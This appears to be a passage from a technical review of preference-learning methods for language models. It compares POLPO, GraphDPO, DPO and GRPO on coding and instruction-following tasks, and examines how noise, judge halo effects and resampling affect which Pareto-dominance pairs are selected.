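POLPO gives each response the same score as DPO does, $s = \beta\,h(y)$, where $h(y)$ measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. It converts these scores into probabilities of complete rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, a standard statistical model of rankings. The model fills the places from best to worst. At each place, it picks one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to $w = e^{s}$. The ranking X, Y, Z therefore has probability

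$$\frac{w_X}{w_X + w_Y + w_Z} \cdot \frac{w_Y}{w_Y + w_Z}$$

Three of the six possible rankings put X above Z: X, Y, Z; X, Z, Y; and Y, X, Z. POLPO adds up their probabilities. With $W = w_X + w_Y + w_Z$, the sum is

$$\frac{w_X}{W}\left(\frac{w_Y}{w_Y + w_Z} + \frac{w_Z}{w_Y + w_Z}\right) + \frac{w_Y}{W} \cdot \frac{w_X}{w_X + w_Z} = \frac{w_X}{w_X + w_Z} = \sigma(s_X - s_Z)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this sum, which equals the DPO loss for preferring X over Z. Y's score cancels, so the loss doesn't push it up or down.

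With several comparisons, the POLPO loss differs from the sum of separate DPO losses. Suppose one correct program dominates two wrong ones, and all three have equal scores. The correct program then ranks first with probability 1/3. Summing the DPO losses treats the two comparisons as independent, each with probability 1/2, which gives 1/4. The actual probability is higher because a ranking that puts the correct program above one wrong program is more likely to put it above the other as well.

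The same calculation for the five candidates from the first section shows how much this changes training. Their four dominance pairs are consistent with 15 of the 120 possible rankings. The table gives the push on each response when all scores are equal. POLPO's values are rescaled so that E has the same push under both losses.

| Loss | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate DPO losses | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
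| POLPO | 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −3 |

The two losses start in nearly the same direction.

### GraphDPO and the cost of exact rankings

*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related loss called GraphDPO. For each response that dominates at least one other, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of picking that response from a set of it and the responses it dominates. GraphDPO averages these losses over the dominating responses, and it also reduces to DPO for a single pair.

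If all five candidates have equal scores, the probability of picking B from B, D and E is 1/3, the probability of picking C from C and E is 1/2, and the probability of picking D from D and E is 1/2. The product is 1/12, but the probability that all four comparisons hold in one ranking is 15/120, or 1/8. The two losses agree, up to a constant factor, only when each response has at most one immediate dominator, and here E has two, C and D. Yamashita and colleagues found that the losses differed in about 80–90% of the coding groups that contained a dominance pair.

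GraphDPO can work with any partial order, but its published coding experiments don't test dominance. Liu and colleagues sorted programs into layers by the share of tests passed and compared only programs in different layers. X would still rank above Y under this ordering. On APPS, a set of programming problems, GraphDPO reached 72.93% without reference solutions and GRPO reached 68.67%.

Summing over compatible rankings is an older statistical idea. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) notes that most work on Plackett–Luce models kept to special cases, such as pairs or a person's top few choices, because general partial orders are hard to compute with. POLPO can calculate the sum exactly because each group has only 8 or 16 responses. If $R$ is the set of responses not yet ranked, the probability $H(R)$ of completing the ranking without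 violating a comparison is

$$H(R) = \sum_{i} \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in R} w_j}\, H(R \setminus \{i\}), \qquad H(\varnothing) = 1$$

The outer sum covers only responses that no other response left in $R$ dominates. The denominator covers every response in $R$, including dominated ones, because training has to reduce the probability of choosing those. Eight responses have only 256 subsets, and the calculation added less than 0.1% to training time in the coding experiments.

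### Learning to write FizzBuzz

Yamashita and colleagues first tested the method on a small artificial task. The target program prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and the number itself otherwise. Each input from 1 to 60 is a separate check.

The policy, which is not a language model, fills in three branches of a fixed program. For each branch, it chooses a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three words, and the program uses the first branch whose divisor divides the input. This gives about 5.5 million possible programs, of which two are correct. Uniform random search would find a correct program 0.18 times on average in the full budget of 512,000 samples.

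Yamashita and colleagues also ran the POLPO loss with two other orderings. POLPO-All ranks only fully correct programs above the rest, and POLPO-Rate ranks programs by pass rate. The table gives the number of runs, out of five with different random seeds, that reached the target of a 0.9 probability of writing a correct program.

| Divisors | GRPO, all-pass | GRPO, pass rate | POLPO-All | POLPO-Rate | POLPO |
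|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 and 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 and 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

POLPO needed an average of 96,000 to 100,000 samples for each pair of divisors. For 3 and 5, limiting the divisors to 15 or less cuts the number of possible programs to about 74,000, and POLPO then needed 82,000 samples on average. The full search space is 75 times larger but required only about 18% more samples. In the smaller space, the all-pass reward worked in all five runs, taking 131,000 samples, because the policy found correct programs by chance.

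A pass rate can mislead when the divisors are 3 and 11. Only 33 is a multiple of both among the inputs up to 60. A program that checks for 3 and then for 11 prints "Fizz" for 33 and passes the other 59 checks. Another program might check for 33 first and then for 3, but have no useful branch for 11. It gets 33 right but fails on 11, 22, 44 and 55, so it passes 56 checks. The first program has the higher pass rate, although the second already has the branch for 33 in the right place. Neither program dominates the other, because each passes a check that the other fails.

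GRPO with the pass-rate reward appears to have become stuck in this way. After 153,600 samples, its programs passed 98.07% of checks on average, but the probability that they handled 33 correctly was only 0.03%, compared with 99.28% for POLPO.

POLPO-Rate uses the same loss, starting policy and optimiser settings as POLPO, so comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the ordering. The comparison is good evidence that dominance can help when one check is rare and hard to satisfy. But POLPO's developers chose the task, and the policy they tested picks its branches from three independent tables of probabilities, which a language model doesn't do.

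### When pass rates mislead language models

Independent evidence suggests that pass rates are a poor guide for language models too. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with all-pass and pass-rate rewards. The pass-rate reward distinguished between many more programs but did not reliably improve performance. With GRPO, Qwen3-4B solved 44.2% of test problems after pass-rate training and 46.4% after all-pass training, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 40.9% and 40.6%, respectively.

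To find out why, they examined 392 problems on which none of the model's 16 programs passed every test. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged whether each program was close to a correct solution or took an unpromising approach. On 225 of the problems (57.4%), the pass-rate reward encouraged at least one program with an unpromising approach and discouraged at least one that was nearly correct. In one example, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, so it ranked above a program that needed only a small fix.

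Dominance would avoid this mistake only if the nearly correct program passed a test that the brute-force program failed. If it passed only some of the tests that the brute-force program passed, dominance would also prefer the brute-force program. The study didn't test dominance, so it supports the criticism of pass rates more than it supports dominance as a remedy.

### Code: separating the pairs from the loss

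The most informative test of POLPO on language models used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three tests each. Yamashita and colleagues trained two models on 374 of these problems, with each model writing eight new programs per problem at each step. They measured how often each model's program passed all three tests on 500 other problems. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this pass rate over three training runs, in percent.

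| Ordering | Training loss | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 30.00 | 62.40 |
| All-pass | GRPO | 41.47 ± 0.95 | 66.53 ± 0.31 |
| Pass rate | GRPO | 42.47 ± 0.64 | 66.60 ± 0.53 |
| Dominance | GRPO | 40.53 ± 0.42 | 66.20 ± 0.35 |
| Dominance | DPO | 39.73 ± 2.30 | 66.27 ± 0.76 |
| Dominance | GraphDPO | 41.27 ± 1.42 | 65.87 ± 0.99 |
| All-pass | POLPO (POLPO-All) | 39.93 ± 1.70 | 66.40 ± 0.69 |
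| Pass rate | POLPO (POLPO-Rate) | 42.00 ± 1.91 | 67.40 ± 2.11 |
| Dominance | POLPO | 44.73 ± 0.61 | 67.93 ± 0.83 |

Training on Pareto dominance beat GRPO with pass-rate rewards only when it used the POLPO loss. With GRPO, DPO or GraphDPO, it did slightly worse on both models. GDPO, which normalises each test's results separately, reached 36.47% on the smaller model and 66.60% on the larger one.

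With the POLPO loss held fixed, replacing the pass-rate ordering with dominance raised accuracy by 2.7 points on the smaller model and 0.5 on the larger one. Neither difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, given only three runs each and the variation between them. The difference is clearer in the average share of tests passed, which rose from 48.5% to 52.4% on the smaller model and from 71.9% to 75.5% on the larger one. This is surprising because the pass rate measures that same share.

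It's also surprising because the two orderings rarely differ on MBPP. They can differ only when two programs in a group conflict, meaning each passes a test the other fails. Yamashita and colleagues found conflicting programs alongside a dominance pair in at most about 7% of groups for the smaller model and 2% for the larger one. Groups with different results but no dominance pair made up at most another 1%. Training the larger model used 1,870 groups, so the orderings could have differed in only about 56 of them. That seems too few to explain a gain of 3.6 points in the average share of tests passed, and some of the gain may be due to chance.

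### Why plain DPO did worse on the same pairs

On the smaller model, POLPO scored five points higher than DPO trained on the same kind of pairs. Yamashita and colleagues attribute the gain to combining dominance with a joint ranking loss. Other differences between the methods could also have contributed.

One difference is how much each group counts. The DPO version averages its loss over all the dominance pairs in a group, so a group with a single pair pushes the model towards the better responses as hard as a group with four correct and four wrong programs, which has 16 pairs. At equal scores, POLPO pushes about five times as hard in the second group as in the first. A DPO loss could also give more weight to groups with more pairs by summing over the pairs instead of averaging.

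POLPO also used a higher learning rate than DPO on MBPP, 2.5 times as high for the smaller model and five times as high for the larger one. Each method's rate was chosen by testing five candidates on problems held out from training, which is fairer than using one rate for all. But with only 75 held-out problems, the standard error of an accuracy near 40% is almost six percentage points, so the choice was partly luck. GRPO with dominance reused the rate chosen for ordinary GRPO.

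That GRPO run is the most puzzling result for the claim that the joint loss matters. It gave each response the weight POLPO would give it when all responses have equal scores. Those weights were probably close to the ones POLPO used throughout training, because Yamashita and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001. At that value, a response's log-probability would have to rise by 100 to raise its score by 0.1. If so, the four-point gap between the two methods must come mostly from something else, such as the learning rate or the fact that GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length.

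Every method used the same learning rate on APPS, so it can't explain the results there. After POLPO training, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B passed all the tests on 25.9% of 1,000 introductory problems, compared with 21.7% after DPO on dominance pairs, 21.8% after GraphDPO and 23.3% after GRPO with pass rates. The next-best method, REINFORCE++ with an all-pass reward, reached 24.3%, or 16 fewer problems than POLPO. These figures come from one training run per method.

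A third coding experiment trained the same model on AceCode, a larger set of problems, and tested it on two other benchmarks, again with one run per method. POLPO scored highest on three of the four test suites, leading the next-best method by three, seven and five problems, and tied with all-pass GRPO on the fourth. Its learning rate was four times as high as the other methods'. DPO on dominance pairs scored below both GRPO rewards on all four suites.

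Conflicting programs were more common on APPS and AceCode, where about 14–23% of groups contained both a conflict and a dominance pair. Running POLPO-Rate on these two datasets would have tested the ordering much better than MBPP did, but Yamashita and colleagues didn't report doing so.

### Instructions with several constraints

Yamashita and colleagues also trained models to follow instructions with several checkable constraints, such as a word limit or a required format. IFM5 has up to five constraints per prompt and MulDimIF has up to eight, and the response had to satisfy all of them. MathIF combines up to three constraints with a mathematics problem, which the response also had to answer correctly. The IFM5 and MulDimIF experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and three training runs. The MathIF results below are for Qwen3-0.6B with step-by-step thinking enabled and appear to come from one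 run per method.

| Training method | IFM5 (%) | MulDimIF (%) | MathIF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.1 | 57.3 | 6.2 |
| GRPO, all-pass | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 88.3 ± 0.2 | 22.6 |
| GRPO, pass rate | 57.1 ± 1.7 | 89.1 ± 1.0 | 30.7 |
| GDPO | 56.8 ± 0.3 | 88.6 ± 0.5 | 23.3 |
| GraphDPO on dominance | 59.6 ± 2.2 | 89.7 ± 0.8 | 24.8 |
| DPO on dominance pairs | 61.0 ± 0.6 | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 31.9 |
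| POLPO | 61.3 ± 0.2 | 90.1 ± 0.7 | 33.8 |

On IFM5, plain DPO on dominance pairs did almost as well as POLPO, and both beat the pass-rate reward by about four points. For these tasks, all methods used the same learning rate, and the DPO loss was "non-normalised", which probably means it no longer averaged over each group's pairs. This removed two possible causes of the gap on MBPP, and most of the gap disappeared.

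The gain over the pass-rate reward on IFM5 may come more from the loss than from dominance. Only 8.9% of groups contained both a conflict and a dominance pair at the start of training, and 1.4% did at the end, so pass rates and dominance usually gave the same order. Even on prompts with one constraint, where the two orderings are identical, DPO on dominance pairs scored 92.4% and the pass-rate reward 90.1%. On MulDimIF, 31.2% of groups had such a conflict at the start, yet DPO on dominance pairs did no better than the pass-rate reward. The GRPO runs also had a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which could have held them back. The experiments don't include training with the POLPO loss on pass-rate rankings, which would help to separate these effects.

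On MathIF, POLPO's lead over DPO is eight of 420 questions. With thinking disabled, POLPO scored 21.4%, all-pass GRPO 20.2% and pass-rate GRPO 19.3%. POLPO satisfied all the constraints on 81.4% of questions, compared with 55.7% for all-pass GRPO, but answered fewer questions correctly (26.9% compared with 31.4%).

### Groups that teach nothing

POLPO learns only from groups in which at least one response dominates another, which Yamashita and colleagues name as its main limitation. If a group contained only X and Y, the loss would be zero, even though both programs still fail a test. A pass-rate reward would produce an update, though not necessarily a useful one.

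They measured how often groups contained a dominance pair. The last column of the table excludes groups in which every response passed every check, since no method can learn from those.

| Task | All groups, start → end of training (%) | Groups not fully solved, start → end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | 76 → 54 | 84 → 73 |
| AceCode | 72 → 50 | 74 → 62 |
| IFM5 | 47.7 → 14.0 | 57.7 → 32.1 |
| MulDimIF | 74.8 → 11.1 | 89.0 → 71.2 |
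| MathIF, thinking enabled | 75.2 → 52.5 | 79.2 → 86.0 |

On MBPP, 56–57% of the smaller model's groups and about 30% of the larger model's had a dominance pair late in training. Much of the decline in dominance pairs across tasks is a sign of success, because a group has none when every response passes every check. On MulDimIF, the share of such groups rose from 16.0% to 84.4%.

At the start of training, dominance gave a signal in almost exactly as many groups as the pass rate did on all three instruction tasks. On IFM5, dominance and the pass rate each gave a signal in 47.7% of groups, while the all-pass reward gave one in 17.7%. POLPO can therefore learn from partial success nearly as often as a pass-rate reward can, without ranking two responses when each passes a check the other fails.

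The stated limitation was rare in these experiments. Groups whose responses had different results but no dominance pair made up at most about 1% of groups in the coding tasks and 1.3% in the instruction tasks. In most groups without a signal, every response had the same results. This was true of 84.7% of groups at the end of training on IFM5. Every response passed all the checks in 56.5% of groups, and every response failed the same checks in another 28%. Pass rates can't order the responses in that 28% either, so learning from them would require more varied samples.

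Pass-or-fail scores help to keep the yield high because they produce many ties. If two responses each pass every check with probability 1/2, independently, then with $K$ checks

$$P(\text{one dominates the other}) = 2\left[\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{K} - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{K}\right]$$

If five checks are independent and each passes half the time, the chance that one of two responses dominates the other is 41%, compared with about 6% for five independent continuous scores. With 60 such checks the chance is practically zero. POLPO still learned FizzBuzz from 60 checks because their results were far from independent, as one correct branch gives the right output for many inputs. If the checks measured unrelated qualities, their results would be less correlated, and adding more checks could leave most groups without a dominance pair.

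## How stable the selected pairs are

Unit tests usually give the same result each time they run on the same program, so rerunning POLPO's tests would produce the same dominance pairs. Reward models and language-model judges are less dependable. A pair might disappear when a judge rescores the responses, the model samples different responses, or a developer adds a criterion or changes the reward model. Training can also vary between runs on identical pairs. A method that handles one of these problems well can still do badly on another.

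### Noisy scores

Researchers in multi-objective optimisation worked on noisy scores long before preference pairs were built for language models. Teich (2001), in *Pareto-Front Exploration with Uncertain Objectives*, defined a probability of dominance for objectives known only to lie within intervals. Hughes (2001), in *Evolutionary Multi-objective Ranking with Uncertainty and Noise*, changed the ranking step of genetic algorithms to allow for noise. Fieldsend and Everson, in *Multi-objective optimisation in the presence of uncertainty*, calculate the probability that one option dominates another as the product of the probabilities that it is better on each criterion, when noise is independent across criteria.

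The same rule shows how often noise changes a preference pair. Suppose that response $a$ truly leads response $b$ by $\Delta_i$ on criterion $i$, and that the noise in the measured difference is normally distributed. If we measure each gap in standard deviations of that noise, then

$$P(a \text{ appears to dominate } b) = \prod_{i=1}^{M} \Phi(\Delta_i), \qquad P(b \text{ appears to dominate } a) = \prod_{i=1}^{M} \Phi(-\Delta_i)$$

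where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For a gap of 1, it is 0.841. The table compares dominance with an equal-weight sum.

| True gaps | Dominance: right (%) | Reversed (%) | Unordered (%) | Sum: right (%) | Reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 70.8 | 2.5 | 26.7 | 92.1 | 7.9 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 59.6 | 0.4 | 40.0 | 95.8 | 4.2 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 93.3 | under 0.1 | 6.7 | over 99.9 | under 0.1 |
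| 1, 0 | 42.1 | 7.9 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 24.0 |

With three gaps of 1, dominance leaves out two pairs in five but almost never reverses one. The sum orders every pair and gets about one in 24 wrong. Much of the difference in reversals comes from leaving pairs out. If the sum also skipped pairs whose totals differed by less than about 2.57, it would keep 60% of pairs, as dominance does, and reverse only 0.07%. It would do better than dominance here because it uses the size of each gap, while dominance uses only the sign. But the sum with a cut-off would still label pairs on which the criteria disagree whenever one gap was large enough.

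When two responses truly tie on a criterion, noise makes one of them appear better. Half the time, that is the response that is worse on the other criterion, so the pair becomes incomparable, however large the gap there. About 88% of the pairs that GPDPO recovers contain a tie, but it computes rewards with fixed rules, so scoring the same responses again would give the same ties. A developer who replaced those rules with a reward model would lose many of these pairs.

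Noise can also hide a real conflict. If the true gaps are +1 and −1, neither response dominates, but the dominance rule still orders the pair 26.7% of the time, and each response is preferred in half of those cases. With gaps of +2 and −2, the rate falls to 4.4%.

Fieldsend and Everson also calculate that, with $M$ criteria, one of two identical options appears to dominate the other with probability $2^{1-M}$. This equals the yield for independent criteria scored without noise, so a developer can't tell from the yield alone whether the scores contain any information.

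Suppose the noise in each score difference among the five candidates has a standard deviation of one point. The dominance rule would still select B over E almost every time, but it would select C over E only 84% of the time and B over D only 71%. It would also select A over E about 16% of the time, because E leads A by only one point in harmlessness.

### Errors shared across criteria

These figures all assume independent errors. But one judge often scores every criterion, as in the MINT experiments, and an overall impression of a response can then affect all its scores, which psychologists call a halo effect. For example, a judge may score a response too high on helpfulness, honesty and correctness together because it is confident and well formatted. Agreement between the criteria is then weaker evidence that the response is better.

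The next table shows the effect for three criteria. The first three results are for a response that truly leads by 1 on each criterion, and the last column is for two equally good responses.

| Correlation between errors | Dominance: right (%) | Reversed (%) | Sum: reversed (%) | Equal responses ordered anyway (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 67.8 | 3.4 | 11.0 | 50 |
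| 1 | 84.1 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 100 |

Shared errors raise the yield but make the pairs less reliable. When the errors are identical across criteria, the three scores amount to one independent check, and dominance reverses this pair as often as the sum does. Shared errors also hide conflicts between criteria. If one response truly leads by 1 on two criteria and trails by 1 on the third, dominance orders the pair 13.3% of the time when errors are independent and 31.7% when they are identical.

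In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured halo in essay marking. Twelve language models marked 977 Portuguese essays on five skills. After adjusting for essay quality and each judge's harshness, the correlation between one judge's marks for different skills ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Asking for each skill in a separate call lowered the median correlation for six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16. If errors in preference scores had these median correlations, dominance on two criteria would order about 60% of pairs of equally good responses with a single call and 55% with separate calls, compared with 50% if the errors were independent. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the judges showed more halo than trained human markers, but regards the question as unresolved.

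The judges also differed in harshness, by up to 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. A constant difference doesn't affect preference pairs, because taking the same amount off both responses leaves the gap unchanged. Harshness matters when different versions of a judge score the two responses. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points. If a developer kept the old scores for the original responses and scored fresh samples with the new version, the originals could appear to dominate the fresh samples. Rescoring both responses with one version avoids this.

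### Changing the other responses

Xu and colleagues tested how much GD²PO's filter, which drops responses with mixed signals, depends on the other responses in a group. They held fixed a partly trained model's 512 responses to 128 prompts, along with their rewards, and changed the rest of the group.

| Change to the group | Decisions changed, two rewards (%) | Decisions changed, three rewards (%) |
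|---|---|---|
| Enlarged from 4 responses to 64 | 16.19 | 27.09 |
| All peers replaced, group of 4 | 9.15 | 15.92 |
| All peers replaced, group of 16 | 9.63 | 12.39 |
| All peers replaced, group of 64 | 5.43 | 6.09 |

Exact ties may explain why enlarging the group had the largest effect. If four responses are all correct, each is exactly average on correctness, and the filter treats that as neutral. Adding a few wrong responses lowers the average, which puts the original four above it. The filter then drops any of the four with shorter reasoning than average, because its correctness and reasoning length now conflict, even though the response itself hasn't changed.

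Each percentage is based on 65,536 comparisons, but these reuse the same 512 responses, and each set of rewards had only one training run. The percentages also don't cover noisy dominance pairs. If two responses and their scores are fixed, the corresponding rate of change for dominance would be zero by definition. This is an advantage over filtering by the group average, but it applies only to the ordering.

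Extraction rules can make the selected pairs depend on the other sampled responses again. Suppose the rule pairs the highest-scoring of eight responses with the lowest-scoring. If the model samples eight more from the same distribution, the original pair remains the widest only 23% of the time. Reward Consistency Sampling has a similar weakness because it keeps only the dominance pair with the widest gap on the current objective. Keeping every dominance pair avoids this problem because new responses can only add pairs.

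The first front also changes as more responses are sampled. About 38% of the responses in the first front of eight samples would drop out after eight more with two independent criteria, and 27% would with three. In frontier-based selection, a response could therefore lose its place on the chosen side because the model produced one that dominates it.

Sampling more responses doesn't necessarily improve the selected pairs. Xiao and colleagues increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200, always pairing the highest-reward response with the lowest. Results fluctuated or declined for most of their models. They had more success when they took the best of all the samples as chosen and the worst of only five as rejected.

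Noise may contribute to this, because the top response in a large sample is often partly lucky. If true quality and scoring error are both normally distributed with equal variance, half of the top response's lead over the average is expected to be error. Fieldsend and Everson describe the same problem for Pareto fronts, where lucky scores make the estimated front look better than is possible.

### Adding a criterion or changing the scorer

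Adding a criterion can't reverse a dominance pair if the old scores stay the same. The pair either survives or its responses become incomparable, because the previously dominated response is still worse on at least one of the old criteria. A new dominance pair can appear only if the two responses were tied on every old criterion. With a weighted sum, a new criterion can reverse a pair if its weight and the difference between the responses' scores on it are large enough.

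The number of pairs that remain depends on what the new criterion measures. In HelpSteer, conflict rates rose only slightly as criteria were added, so most pairs without a conflict would probably remain. By contrast, two independent new criteria would remove about three-quarters of the pairs.

Replacing the reward model can reverse dominance pairs, because every score may change. Some of the change is noise, but two models may also measure different things under the same name. One model's harmlessness score might reflect caution, while another's reflects only the absence of dangerous information. Averaging their scores would then define a new criterion rather than better estimate the old one.

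*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) provides the closest measurement of overlap, for pairs selected with weighted rewards. It trains a model to reconstruct text from another language model's internal activations, using several reward components to select preference pairs. Rewards with slightly different weights selected the same pair for 97.8% of the inputs where both gave a pair. Changing the components had a much larger effect, reducing this overlap to 60.2% in one comparison and 14.2% in another. These comparisons don't test resampled scores or dominance.

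*When Data is the Algorithm* used an independent reward model to check the labels in existing preference datasets. The model flagged some pairs as possibly misordered, but fewer in a dataset of code preferences, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to recognise. The reward model, rather than the original labels, could be wrong. Training with Reward Consistency Sampling also helped when ArmoRM supplied the scores. This suggests that the method works with another scorer, but not that it selects the same pairs.

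### Margins and repeated scoring

The simplest protection against noise is a minimum margin, which means keeping a pair only if the chosen response leads by at least a fixed amount on every criterion. MINT's margin is looser because it applies only to the difference between the chosen response's lower score and the rejected response's lower score.

Epsilon-dominance instead allows small deficits. In a form suited to preference pairs, $a$ beats $b$ if it is no more than $\varepsilon$ worse on any criterion and more than $\varepsilon$ better on at least one. The table shows how these rules and repeated scoring perform under independent noise, with both the margin and $\varepsilon$ set to one standard deviation of the noise in a single score difference.

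| Rule | True gaps of 1, 1, 1: found (%) | True gaps of +1, −1: wrongly ordered (%) | Scoring cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 59.6 | 26.7 | 1 |
| Minimum margin | 12.5 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Epsilon-dominance | 82.5 | 52.2 | 1 |
| Dominance on the average of two scorings | 78.2 | 14.5 | 2 |
| Dominance on the average of four scorings | 93.3 | 4.4 | 4 |
| Dominance in both of two separate scorings | 35.5 | 3.6 | 2 |

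The margin removes most false pairs but also most of the true ones. It keeps mainly pairs with large differences and discards any that tie on a criterion. The developer must also set a margin for each criterion, so the scale of the scores matters again.

Epsilon-dominance finds more true pairs but also orders twice as many conflicting ones. With $\varepsilon$ set to one point, it prefers A to E among the five candidates, despite A's lower harmlessness. Unlike ordinary dominance or a weighted sum, it can also produce a cycle. For example, if three responses score (5, 5, 5), (3, 6, 6) and (4, 4, 7), then with $\varepsilon = 1$ the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

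Probabilistic dominance uses the size of the noise to estimate the probability that one response truly dominates the other, and keeps a pair only if that probability reaches a threshold. Fieldsend and Everson's formula gives this probability if the measured gaps are substituted for the true ones, assuming that every true score was equally likely beforehand. At a 95% threshold, a response that leads by the same amount on every criterion must lead by at least 1.95 standard deviations with two criteria, 2.12 with three and 2.32 with five.

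If the five candidates' scores are measurements and the noise in each difference is again one point, this rule keeps B over E and D over E. It drops C over E, which has a probability of 84%, and B over D, which has 71%. With all four pairs, training would have pushed B up twice as hard as C and left D where it was. With the two that remain, it pushes B and D up equally and doesn't push C at all. These two pairs are more reliable, but the model no longer learns from them that B is better than D.

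The developer also needs a good estimate of the noise. In one of Fieldsend and Everson's examples, ten evaluations of each option gave a dominance probability of 0.63 with the true noise level and 0.56 with a level estimated from those evaluations. They suggest combining the estimates from many options, which would also work for responses if the noise is similar across prompts. When the form of the noise is unknown, they score both options repeatedly and count how often one score vector dominates the other. This also captures errors that affect several criteria at once, if the errors vary between scorings.

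Developers can reduce repeated scoring by concentrating it on close pairs. *Efficient Computation of Probabilistic Dominance in Robust Multi-Objective Optimization* (2019) describes an earlier technique that re-evaluates options only when their confidence intervals overlap on at least one objective. *Racing Multi-Objective Selection Probabilities* (2014) describes another that runs a series of evaluations for each objective and stops after at most 15. Half of the pairs with one true lead and one true tie remain incomparable however many times they are scored, because averaging shrinks the noise on the tied criterion without changing its sign.

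Calling the same judge repeatedly also can't remove its consistent mistakes. In Sunkavalli's essay scores, variation between repeated calls accounted for 7.8% of the total variance, and disagreements between judges about particular essays for 14.3%. Averaging repeated calls to one judge would remove at most the 7.8%, which would reduce the typical size of the two errors combined by about a fifth.

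An ensemble of different judges or reward models can average out some of the remaining disagreement, but it can't remove mistakes that all its members share. The variance calculation doesn't reveal these shared mistakes because it counts them as real differences between essays. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) concludes that cheaper decision models are wrong in the same places as language-model judges, so adding one to an ensemble may help less than its apparent independence suggests.

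Many reward models always give the same text the same score, so errors that scoring a pair again would miss may appear only when the wording changes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines a reward model as unstable on a pair if an edit that preserves the meaning and the human preference reverses the model's preference. A developer could therefore paraphrase both responses, score several versions, and keep the pair only if the dominance relation holds across most of them. Paraphrasing takes extra work, and some paraphrases may change a quality the developer wants to measure, such as tone.

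### Steadiness of training

Training can run smoothly on poor pairs. None of the 84 models in Xiao and colleagues' comparison of extraction rules did worse than its starting model, even when the rewards in each pair were very close. DPO's tolerance of different pairs is useful, but it makes the absence of visible failure weak evidence that the labels are right.

Xu and colleagues report that GPDPO achieved higher rewards without a faster loss of variety in the model's responses. Over the last 50 steps with three rewards, the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, averaged 0.0795 for GPDPO, 0.0746 for GRPO and 0.0719 for GD²PO, each in a single run. The POLPO experiments repeated training, and the smaller model's MBPP results varied more between seeds with DPO than with POLPO, so the loss function may affect how much results vary even when the ordering is the same.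 None of these experiments separates the randomness of training from changes in the selected pairs.

### A test of whether the pairs return

No published study appears to have rebuilt a set of dominance pairs with fresh scores or another reward model and reported how many returned. Such a test would need little new technology:

1. Fix a set of prompts and sample perhaps ten responses to each.
2. Score every response twice with the same judge, using separate calls for each criterion, and once more with a different scorer. For a deterministic reward model, use paraphrases for the repeat.
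3. Build pairs from each set of scores using dominance, all-criteria dominance and several weighted sums, keeping the extraction rule the same. Include a weighted sum with a margin that gives the same yield as dominance.
4. Count how many of the original pairs return, reverse or become unordered. Have people judge a sample of each on every criterion.
5. Train on each rebuilt set with several seeds, and compare the differences between sets with the differences between seeds.

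Some pairs would be selected again by chance alone. If the scores were pure noise on three independent criteria, a dominance pair would be selected again in the same direction 12.5% of the time, and a weighted-sum pair 50% of the time. A fair comparison would therefore measure each rule against its own chance level. The human judgements are needed because two scorers with the same bias could select the same wrong pairs every time.
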